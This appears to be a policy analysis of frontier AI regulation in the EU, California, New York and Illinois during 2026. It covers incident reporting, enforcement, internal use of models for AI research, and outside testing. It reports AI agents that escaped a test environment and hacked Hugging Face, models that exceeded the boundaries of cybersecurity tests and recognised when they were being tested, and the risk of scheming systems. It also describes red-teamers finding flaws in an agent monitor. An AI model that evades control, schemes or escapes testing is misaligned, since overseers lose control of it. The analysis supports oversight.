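The EU took about eight months to pass the omnibus, which entered into force days before the old deadline. European institutions can evidently amend a technology law within a year when they agree on the change and face a deadline. The omnibus also adds a ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

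The rules for general-purpose models avoided this delay because they don't depend on finished standards. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice instead. Soares reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, that X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and that Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign the code must still obey the Act and find another way to show that it does.

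Lawmakers add some of the delay on purpose. New York gave companies a year between the law's signing and their first duties, and the EU gave developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models a year between their first duties and enforcement. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that European supervision was very cooperative during that year. He represents model providers before the regulator, so he has first-hand knowledge but also an interest in good relations. Transition periods help companies that have never written a safety framework. They seem less necessary for the largest developers, most of which had published one before any law required it.

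### Reporting incidents

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists what counts:

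- unauthorised access to a model's weights (its numerical parameters), or a loss of control over it, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- a model that deceives its developer in order to get around safety controls

A catastrophic risk is one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee.

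The attack on Hugging Face met none of these conditions. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August 2026 that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. Nobody was hurt, and the clause on deception does not apply during an evaluation, which OpenAI's agents were undergoing. The later disclosures about Anthropic's and Meta's models also fell outside the law. The office says SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is reasonable for an ordinary data leak, but a swarm of agents that escapes its test environment and breaks into another company is closer to the danger the law was written for. The attack did little damage partly because of luck.

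In September Newsom ordered state agencies to propose changes, including a duty to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). His panel of experts delivered its recommendations about two months later, in mid-November. They would widen the reporting duty and shorten the deadline for reports from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. California's legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.

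A duty to inform the victim might help more than a shorter deadline for reporting to the state. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August and wrote to the Australian agency on 10 September. If SB 53 had covered such break-ins, California would have known by 27 August under the 15-day rule and by 14 August under the 48-hour rule. Australia would have benefited only if California had passed the warning on.

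In the Hugging Face case, a shorter deadline would have changed almost nothing, because OpenAI told the public a day after it recognised the agents as its own. The delay came earlier, during the weeks of warning signs before the break-in. A reporting period that starts at discovery doesn't penalise a company for discovering an incident late, and Mondaq's advice to company lawyers, *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that SB 53 doesn't define "discover". To learn of the danger before the attack, the state would have needed reports of near misses, such as agents reaching the internet without permission but doing no harm.

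The EU did better at learning of these cases. Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before the public heard, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission would soon have the power to fine the companies, which may have encouraged them to be open, although they may also have wanted to explain themselves before the news came out.

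Californians can't easily tell how well their system works. The public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests (CalMatters, 2025). The governor and legislators can receive them, possibly with redactions. Secrecy protects details that an attacker could use, but it also prevents outsiders from distinguishing a year without incidents from a year in which companies failed to report them. Even Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

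### SB 53 after a year

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by 13 writers for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reviews SB 53 a year after Newsom signed it. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" much like Collingridge's, in which early rules may entrench policies that don't work and late ones may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by making companies disclose how they manage risks, which gives lawmakers better evidence for later rules. Companies design their own precautions, and public bodies check their claims.

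The dangers became real faster than the system for checking them developed. Carnegie's analysis concludes that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It still describes SB 53 as a critical first step, and New York and Illinois have copied the law's approach.

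Their case for the law depends on the "verify" in "trust but verify", which has been the weaker part so far. Before the law took effect, ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, warned that the law contained no systematic way to verify compliance and that the state would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of its attorney general. The events of 2026 largely support this warning. Most of what California knows about the attack on Hugging Face comes from OpenAI and from investigators OpenAI chose to admit.

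### What governments have enforced

The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, first used its new powers three weeks after they took effect. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a law firm's note published by Mondaq, gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data.

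OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of the AI Office's information requests. Their voluntary disclosures about the summer's incidents had not satisfied the office, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews. A request is an early step in enforcement and includes a deadline and a warning of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model and then demand changes or impose a fine.

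Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. The Commission insists it does. A company that disagrees could go to court, and a ruling might then come years after the incident.

A Commission spokesman says the requests have already made companies hand over information but declined to give details, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP report in The New Indian Express. So outsiders can't judge how useful the answers were. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French organisation that campaigned for early use of the powers, told Soares that the first three to six months would set the tone for years. By that measure the AI Office has started promptly, but it still has the harder decisions to make.

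California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has gone further with older laws. In September he opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and around the start of October he subpoenaed OpenAI (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November, about four months after the attack. He accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Press accounts of the lawsuit mention no claim under SB 53.

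Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. He calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and speed before safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports. OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

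The lawsuit shows that a broadly worded law can cover conduct its drafters never imagined, without the delay of passing new legislation. But a court now has to decide whether careless testing of an AI model is a public nuisance, which a specific statute could have settled in advance. Mehta Stein and Harris expected AI liability cases to take from a few years to a decade or more. OpenAI will have replaced the models in question many times by then, so an early court order or a settlement would matter more than the final judgment.

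The penalties also differ greatly. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which only California's attorney general can seek. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, 3 percent is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. A company of that size could treat California's fine as a minor business expense, although it might still fear bad publicity.

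### Staff, money and access

The AI Office has around 125 staff, according to AFP. Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission added 38 of them as enforcement began. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, says this is nowhere near enough. California was also not fully ready to enforce its law. Its duty to report incidents began in January 2026, but in February the Office of Emergency Services had still not released its official reporting system and only listed contact details on its website.

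Government budgets for testing AI are small compared with the money AI companies raise. Britain put an initial £100 million in 2023 into the body that became its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. The US Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024 for the federal testing centre now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. California's AI companies attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a study cited by the Los Angeles Times. That half is more than a thousand times Britain's initial sum and about 18,000 times the American one.

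These ratios exaggerate the problem, because an inspector doesn't need to build a model to examine it. METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for 11 weeks. At that rate, the AI Office's 38 new staff could run about 15 such assessments at once if they did nothing else. Few companies work at the frontier, so staff numbers may be a smaller obstacle than they first appear. But METR's staff are specialists whom AI companies would gladly hire, and they worked inside Anthropic with its cooperation. The 38 officials also have to deal with copyright, deepfakes and complaints.

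Lack of access to a model can delay even a well-staffed regulator. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of US export control orders, and an EU official told AFP that this could happen again. At the pace of AI development METR estimates, a newer model can make such a test partly obsolete within a few months.

Political pressure is harder to fix with money. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under another digital law, President Donald Trump warned that Europe would pay "a very big price". The EU official conceded that the bloc may hesitate to use its full powers on American companies, because Europe depends on their technology. Companies that expect such restraint may take the Act less seriously, even if the AI Office is ready to enforce it.

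### Congress after the 2026 elections

The United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law. The November 2026 elections made one more likely by giving Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. The party holds at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

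Even with these majorities, Democrats would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills need to overcome a filibuster. Trump opposes rules that could slow the industry and favours "self-policing". Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Some Republicans have joined Democrats in proposing to slow AI development, but nobody has shown that so many would vote against their own president.

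Democrats also have to agree among themselves. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports no clear consensus on the core of a bill. The leading proposals include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, and mandatory incident reports. Lawmakers disagree about whether a federal law should override state laws, and they have not decided which committees should be in charge. Some incoming committee leaders oppose a special House panel on AI because it would reduce their authority.

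Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it overrides only weaker state laws, expands incident reporting, and adds duties on recursive self-improvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not accepted the changes, and she may go ahead without him, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. A stronger bill would do more about the dangers that appeared in 2026, but each Republican who withdraws support makes the bill less likely to survive a filibuster or a veto.

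Nat Purser, who works for an organisation that supports compulsory audits, is more hopeful than she was a year ago, citing greater public interest and pressure from state laws. Congress could save time by borrowing from those laws, since their drafters have already worked through many of the definitions. Even so, a bill introduced in January 2027 would take effect in January 2028 at the pace of California's SB 53, in November 2028 at New York's pace, and in April 2030 at the EU's.

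## Do the rules cover AI used inside companies to build other AI?

Companies often use their best models for months before customers can, and much of that use goes into building the next ones. Laws in the EU and three US states cover part of this work. They make large developers consider some of its dangers, but none expressly requires a company to report how much of its research is done by AI or how much faster that research has become.

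### How AI research automation weakens legal triggers

Product laws usually don't apply until a company places a product on the market, which leaves out models that the company is using only for its own research. During that time, a model can influence the design of later models, or break into other organisations' computers, as OpenAI's agents did.

A compute threshold can apply earlier, because a company knows roughly how much computation a training run will take. But AI that improves training methods lowers the computation needed for a given capability. Suppose that amount falls by two-thirds every year. A capability that now takes 10^26 operations, the threshold in all three states, would take a tenth as many in 2.1 years, or in just over one year if research runs twice as fast. The largest developers will probably stay above the threshold because they keep buying more chips. Companies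 just behind them could fall below it with models as capable as those that first worried lawmakers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that such companies may one day pose a catastrophic risk and that this may require further legislation.

Companies can also use a large model to train a small one with similar abilities, a technique called knowledge distillation. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed defined this technique, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. California's definition of a frontier model, which New York later adopted, counts the computation used in the original training run and any later modifications. It doesn't mention the computation another model uses to produce training data.

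Using company size to decide which developers are covered has a different weakness. The states apply most duties only to developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A well-funded start-up that kept its best model for its own research might have no revenue. New York's original law would have been more likely to cover such a company. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the original law applied to models that had cost over $100 million in computation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amended act uses the revenue test to define a large developer. The leading companies' revenue is well above $500 million, so for now the gap concerns newcomers.

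Frequent small updates are a problem for any rule about "new" or "substantially modified" models. If a company ignores changes below 5 percent and improves an internal model's score by 3 percent a week, no update counts as a substantial modification, yet the score more than doubles in half a year. A rule could prevent this by requiring each version to be compared with the last one that the company fully assessed.

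### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act distinguishes AI systems, such as a research agent with access to tools, from the general-purpose models inside them. A system falls under the Act when someone puts it into service, which Article 3(11) defines to include a developer's "own use". For models, the Act mentions only placing on the market. But under Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages that help courts interpret the Act, a model counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper conclude that most models used inside companies would therefore fall under the Act, because internal use normally involves connecting a model to tools and infrastructure.

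The same recital weakens that conclusion by excluding models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could argue that its research agents fit this description. The Commission could reply that a company whose product is a model needs that research to supply its next one. The Commission seems to have the better argument, but a court would have to decide.

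The Act also has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts systems that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development, such as a model that researchers deliberately make deceptive in order to study deception. Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market or goes into service. On Kwon and Casper's narrow reading, the second exemption ends once a company starts using the system for its own work, and neither exemption covers the development of commercial models.

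The Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that they will. They must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

The Code of Practice explains how companies can meet these duties. Its signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to evaluate the model again after certain changes in its computing power, tools or permissions. They also have to report serious incidents involving models that they never release. But a company only has to give the AI Office a detailed Model Report, covering the model's capabilities and test results, when it places the model on the market. Kwon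 and Casper point out that until then, the office mainly receives the company's safety framework, a "high-level description" of its procedures. The office can request more information, but only if it already knows that there is something to ask about.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 covers internal use more explicitly. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. If it is also large, its published safety framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The framework must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". The law doesn't define "extensively", so a company could get different answers depending on whether it measures how many employees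 use the model, how much computing power that use takes or what permissions the model has.

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of whether using their models internally could lead to a catastrophe. They must do this every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that they choose and tell the office about. The law doesn't set a minimum standard for the assessment, so the quality of the summary depends on the company's own framework. The state doesn't receive test results that it could use to check the summary.

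The definition of catastrophic risk creates a larger gap. The harm must include a large death toll or over $1 billion in damage, and the model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Faster AI research is not on that list. A company whose models had doubled the pace of its research would have to mention the speedup only if it had connected it with one of those dangers in its assessment.

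Few people will see the summaries. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required companies to publish their assessments of internal models, but legislators removed that requirement, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The law exempts the summaries from public records requests and restricts them to staff with a specific need to know. The clause that allows the office to pass incident reports and employees' complaints to the legislature doesn't mention the summaries. Legislators may therefore have to write rules for internal use without seeing what companies have reported about it.

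SB 53 requires a company to publish a transparency report about a model's risks when it deploys the model. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a company doesn't have to publish this report for a model it uses only internally.

### Do New York and Illinois go further?

New York and Illinois copied California's clauses on internal use almost word for word. Dunne (2026) sees the three laws as an apparently deliberate set, with Illinois adding an audit requirement when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Both newer laws also require something like registration. In New York, a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state. This helps the state find the companies but not the models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before the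 signing, requires a statement with the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts.

The Illinois audit could reveal more, such as whether a company used a model extensively before reviewing its risks. Every year from 2028, an outside auditor will examine whether a large developer has complied with the law and its own framework, and may read unredacted documents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audit the law's most significant addition. But a company whose framework requires little on research automation can pass the audit without examining that automation closely.

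Employees may be the best independent source of information on internal use. California and Illinois forbid retaliation against staff who report serious dangers, and both states require large developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel. New York's act has no such protection. In California, the new rules cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage critical risks. An engineer outside that group who saw AI research agents evade a restriction would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

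### One model from January to August

Suppose a company trains a model in January 2028 with 2 × 10^26 operations, starts using it in February to build a successor, and releases it in August. The company is large, has signed the EU's Code, and has staff using the model in the EU and all three states. The table assumes that lawmakers don't change the rules before then.

| Month | EU AI Act and Code | California | New York and Illinois |
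|---|---|---|---|
| January (training) | Notify the Commission that the model will pass 10^25 operations | Have a published framework that covers internal use | The same, plus a disclosure statement on file |
| February (first internal use) | Assess systemic risks; no Model Report yet | Review risks and safeguards if the use is "extensive" | Same as California |
| March to July (work on the successor) | Reassess after material changes; report serious incidents | Send confidential risk summaries, normally every three months; report critical incidents within 15 days | Same summaries; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
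| August (release) | Submit the Model Report | Publish a transparency report | Same as California |
| After release | Update the Model Report after material changes | Publish a new report when releasing a substantially modified version | Same as California; Illinois also requires an outside audit each year |

The EU duties before August are the least certain because they apply only if internal use brings the model under the Act. The "own use" argument would be even weaker if only the staff in California used the model and those in Europe had no access to it.

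California might receive its first summary in May, after three months of internal use. The public would learn about the model's risks in August, after six months of internal use. At METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, those six months would contain as much progress as 11 months used to. By then the company might already be using the model's successor internally. If the company decided in August to keep the first model internal, it would never have to publish a transparency report. It could also argue that it did not have to give the EU a Model Report.

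### The case for governing internal use

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) predicted that companies would make that decision more often. It argued that the most valuable work AI can do is AI research, and that the company furthest ahead gains most from automating it. Such a company might release fewer models, because a release also shows competitors what the model can do. So far, the need for revenue has given companies a reason to keep releasing models, and the leading ones still sell new models every few months. But they also keep stronger ones in-house, as METR found at Anthropic.

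A company can also run a model on a much larger scale than its customers do. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, puts the difference in computing power at about 10,000 times. That figure is a rough guess, but the difference in scale explains why tests of the public version may not show much of what the same model can do inside the company.

Stix and colleagues describe two main dangers. The first is that a company could unknowingly automate its research with a "scheming" system, one that secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The system could gain resources and influence over its successors while appearing to do its job. The second is that a company could gain enormous power through an intelligence explosion before the public or the government noticed, which could undermine democratic institutions. Both scenarios are speculative, but the attack on Hugging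 Face supports the narrower claim that AI agents can take serious actions inside a company for weeks before its leaders understand what is happening.

Other industries have long had rules for dangerous work done before a product is sold. Stix and colleagues point to biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, for which governments regulate research, access and internal handling. Kwon and Casper add nuclear plants, where US inspectors work on site, and drug companies, which must submit their plans before testing on people. These comparisons show that early oversight is feasible, although virus samples are easier to define and count than copies of a model.

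Stix and colleagues recommend that AI companies test a model for scheming before using it internally, limit which staff and systems may use it, and set up two internal bodies to oversee it. They also want companies to prepare emergency plans with governments and share information about each model's capabilities and safeguards before its first internal use. In return, governments could offer help with security or energy. Stix and colleagues also reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed laws and found that "deploy" could often be read to include internal use. SB 53, which California passed five months later, rules out that reading of its own terms and addresses internal use in separate clauses.

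### Company thresholds for AI research

State laws let companies decide when a model's research ability becomes dangerous, which is the most important threshold. The American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the state laws lists as an advantage that such laws hold developers to their safety commitments. Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own framework can be fined, so a disagreement about its threshold can become a legal matter.

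The companies chose different thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 rates a model "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It rates a model "Critical" if the model can fully automate research. One sign would be OpenAI making a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic set its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at a doubled pace, far below the fivefold pace in OpenAI's example.

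In November 2026, after METR published its assessment, researchers disagreed about whether Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, it looked as if the company had. Anthropic's published estimates of the speed-up had been rising towards 2 but had not reached it. Mowshowitz notes that the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 listed a speed-up of at least 1.5 six weeks before METR's report, and the figure for Haiku 5.5 was about 1.7.

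Part of the difficulty is deciding whether to count the whole increase in pace or only AI's contribution. METR thinks AI probably caused most of the increase, but not all of it. Suppose the pace has doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI's contribution is a factor of 2/1.2, or about 1.7. The company has then crossed a threshold of 2 for the total pace, but not for AI's contribution alone. METR's range for the total, from about 1.3 to 3, is also too wide to show whether the company has crossed the threshold.

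Anthropic has reportedly since acknowledged crossing the threshold, which in practice ends the dispute. But the company itself had defined the threshold, measured the acceleration and removed most of the relevant evidence from METR's public report. SB 53 forbids misleading statements about compliance with a framework, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Because the estimates are so uncertain, a prosecutor would struggle to prove a violation.

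### Proposals for reporting research automation

California still has to prepare for fully automated AI research, as Carnegie's analysis urges. Several proposals would start with better information. Charnock and colleagues suggest reports to regulators on what a company uses its internal models for, and Lori Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would add duties on recursive self-improvement. Neither would help much if each company kept choosing its own measure.

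A regulator could set the definitions and ask for a few figures that companies can already produce. These might include the pace of improvement on a common set of tests, the share of computing power that research agents use, and the number of changes to important code that no person has reviewed. Companies could also report events, such as the first time a model is allowed to start large training runs without a person's approval. An event is easier to verify than an estimate of acceleration, and it shows more directly whether people still control the research.

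The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in the Senate in September 2025, would go further by requiring developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. But the bill defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, and it prohibits only deployment without compliance. Kwon and Casper note that the bill has no way to enforce the duty to hand over this material against a company that never releases its model. A regular reporting duty with its own penalty would fix this.

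### Trade secrets, vague terms and ordinary tools

Developers object that reports on internal models would reveal their trade secrets. The concern is reasonable for public reports, since details of how AI speeds up research would help competitors do the same. SB 53 already lets companies redact published documents if they explain the redactions and keep the originals for five years. The concern is weaker for confidential reports, but governments can leak or lose data, so a summary of research methods may be safer to share than the methods themselves.

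Critics also complain about vague definitions. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, lists RAISE among the worst state AI policies and warns of excessive paperwork and unclear reporting requirements. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) adds that a broad definition of frontier models burdens models that are fairly harmless. These critics have a point about words such as "extensively", which make it hard for even a careful company to know its duties and which careless companies can use as an excuse. Precise numbers are clearer but become outdated, so California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of frontier models and developers every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department can only recommend changes, and it doesn't have to review the term "extensively".

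A rule about "AI that helps to build AI" could cover almost any modern software team. AI researchers have for years used programs that complete a line of code, search for errors or adjust a model's settings, and regulators don't need quarterly reports on these. Stix and colleagues avoid this problem by restricting their proposals to the most advanced general-purpose systems. Even then, a rule would have to separate an engineer's coding assistant from an agent that runs experiments on its own, and the same model can be both. A practical way to separate them is by what the model is permitted to do. Companies would have to report a model that can, without approval, launch training runs, alter the code that monitors it or direct other agents, but could leave out one that can only suggest changes for a person to read and approve.

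## Can outside testers and auditors keep up?

Company reports about internal models help a regulator only if someone outside the company can check them. Government testers, hired auditors and independent researchers already do some of this work. But their tests become outdated within months, and the companies often decide who examines them and what the examiners can see.

### Why tests age

A benchmark is most useful when the best models pass some of its tasks and fail others. Once they pass nearly all of them, it can't show which model is more capable. Epoch AI released Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5 percent. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated 14 months after releasing it, as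 the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions, aged even faster. The best model scored about half a percent when the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working context. By the higher score, the benchmark was nearly solved in less than six months, though the lower score still leaves room to measure progress.

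The gap between those two scores is a problem for outside testers in general. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out that many early evaluations treated a model like a chatbot. The tester asked a question and marked the reply. A model that fails a task in one reply may succeed if it has tools and a day to work. A tester with simple software can therefore underestimate what the company, or a determined criminal, could get the model to do.

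Making new tests takes a lot of work. METR's current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so it would need longer ones. A person has to do each task to establish how long it takes. If METR wanted 100 tasks of 160 hours each, with one expert attempt at each, the attempts would take 16,000 hours, or about eight years of one person's work. If time horizons keep growing tenfold a year, the best models will go from 16 hours to 160 in a year, while METR's experts are working on the tasks. New tests can also contain mistakes. Epoch's June 2026 update addressed errors in 42 percent of FrontierMath problems.

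An old, easy test of dangerous knowledge is still useful, but only when a model fails it, because that model is probably not dangerous in that respect. A pass leaves the question open, which is how Anthropic ended up with ambiguous results on biological risk. Models can also sometimes recognise tests of behaviour, which makes a good result weaker evidence.

### What can testers do in 30 days?

In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, President Trump told federal agencies to design a voluntary review of AI models. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of models' cyber capabilities to decide which are powerful enough to qualify. Developers can then give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". A draft from May allowed up to 90 days,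 and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

Thirty days is the maximum. A developer can offer a week, or nothing at all, without breaking any rule, because the order rules out mandatory licensing or clearance. But the period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does, so the government could have more time in practice.

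The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced in the House on 10 November, would make reviews compulsory. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, developers would have to give the NSA information about a model's training, safety tests and deployment plans, as well as access to the model before its first release and again after substantial modifications. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more, to check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the NSA missed its deadline.

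Recent projects suggest what testers can do in thirty days. METR reports that in October, two people from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Apollo Research plans to have six people at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace took 11 weeks. Thirty days is enough for automated tests of known dangers and a serious attempt to break a model's safeguards, but not for a laboratory trial or a careful study of how training shaped the model's behaviour.

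Rare misbehaviour is particularly hard to test for because detecting it takes many runs. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each run, the chance that *n* runs all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 1/1,000 and *n* = 3,000, this is about 5 percent, so a tester who sees 3,000 clean runs can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. If customers then give the model a million tasks a day, up to 1,000 incidents a day would still be consistent with the test. To lower the limit to one in a million, the tester needs about 3 million clean runs. Computers can do many runs at once, so this takes money more than time, but somebody also has to design tasks that resemble real use.

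Testers also need secure facilities. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of cybersecurity tests at two outside partners. A tester facing a deadline may rush the setup of the test environment.

### What happens when the government misses the deadline?

Under the Gottheimer–Lawler bill, an understaffed agency would let models through. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes the same criticism of another proposal, in which the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would test each model, but developers could release it if the centre didn't finish in time. The centre's capacity would therefore limit how strong the review could be.

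Suppose five developers each submit four models a year, and the agency has one team that reviews one model at a time. At 30 days each, the team can finish about 12 of the 20 reviews, so eight models are released unexamined. If every review needs the extension, the team finishes six and 14 go unexamined. If models instead had to wait until their reviews were complete, the same shortage would create a growing queue. Harmless models would wait along with dangerous ones, and a hostile or negligent agency could block a company by doing nothing.

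When the agency misses its review deadline, neither automatic release nor further waiting suits every model. Release is less risky if the model stays on the company's own servers than if people can download it. Making only downloadable models wait would limit the queue and let the agency concentrate on decisions that can't be reversed. A company should also not be able to use up the review period by delivering its documents late.

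More money would help under any of these rules. The Great American AI Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted before their FRONTIER Act, would have authorised $100 million a year for the federal centre, according to the legal research group LawAI. That is ten times what Congress set aside for it in 2024. But skilled people may be harder to find than money. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers who could evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight to the private sector.

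### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator can start work before a model is finished, so they don't have to fit everything into the last month before release. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic has compared this arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators keep permanent examiners at the largest banks.

By mid-October 2026, six METR employees had Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the second see more and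 can publish without permission, although Anthropic can require redactions. The third, which only METR has reached, adds employee-like access.

The right to publish is an advance. When METR (2025) reviewed the tests OpenAI had run on its downloadable model gpt-oss-120b, a nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its article to OpenAI for approval. By contrast, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute redactions without revealing what they hide. But Anthropic still removed much of the key evidence from METR's report on the company's pace.

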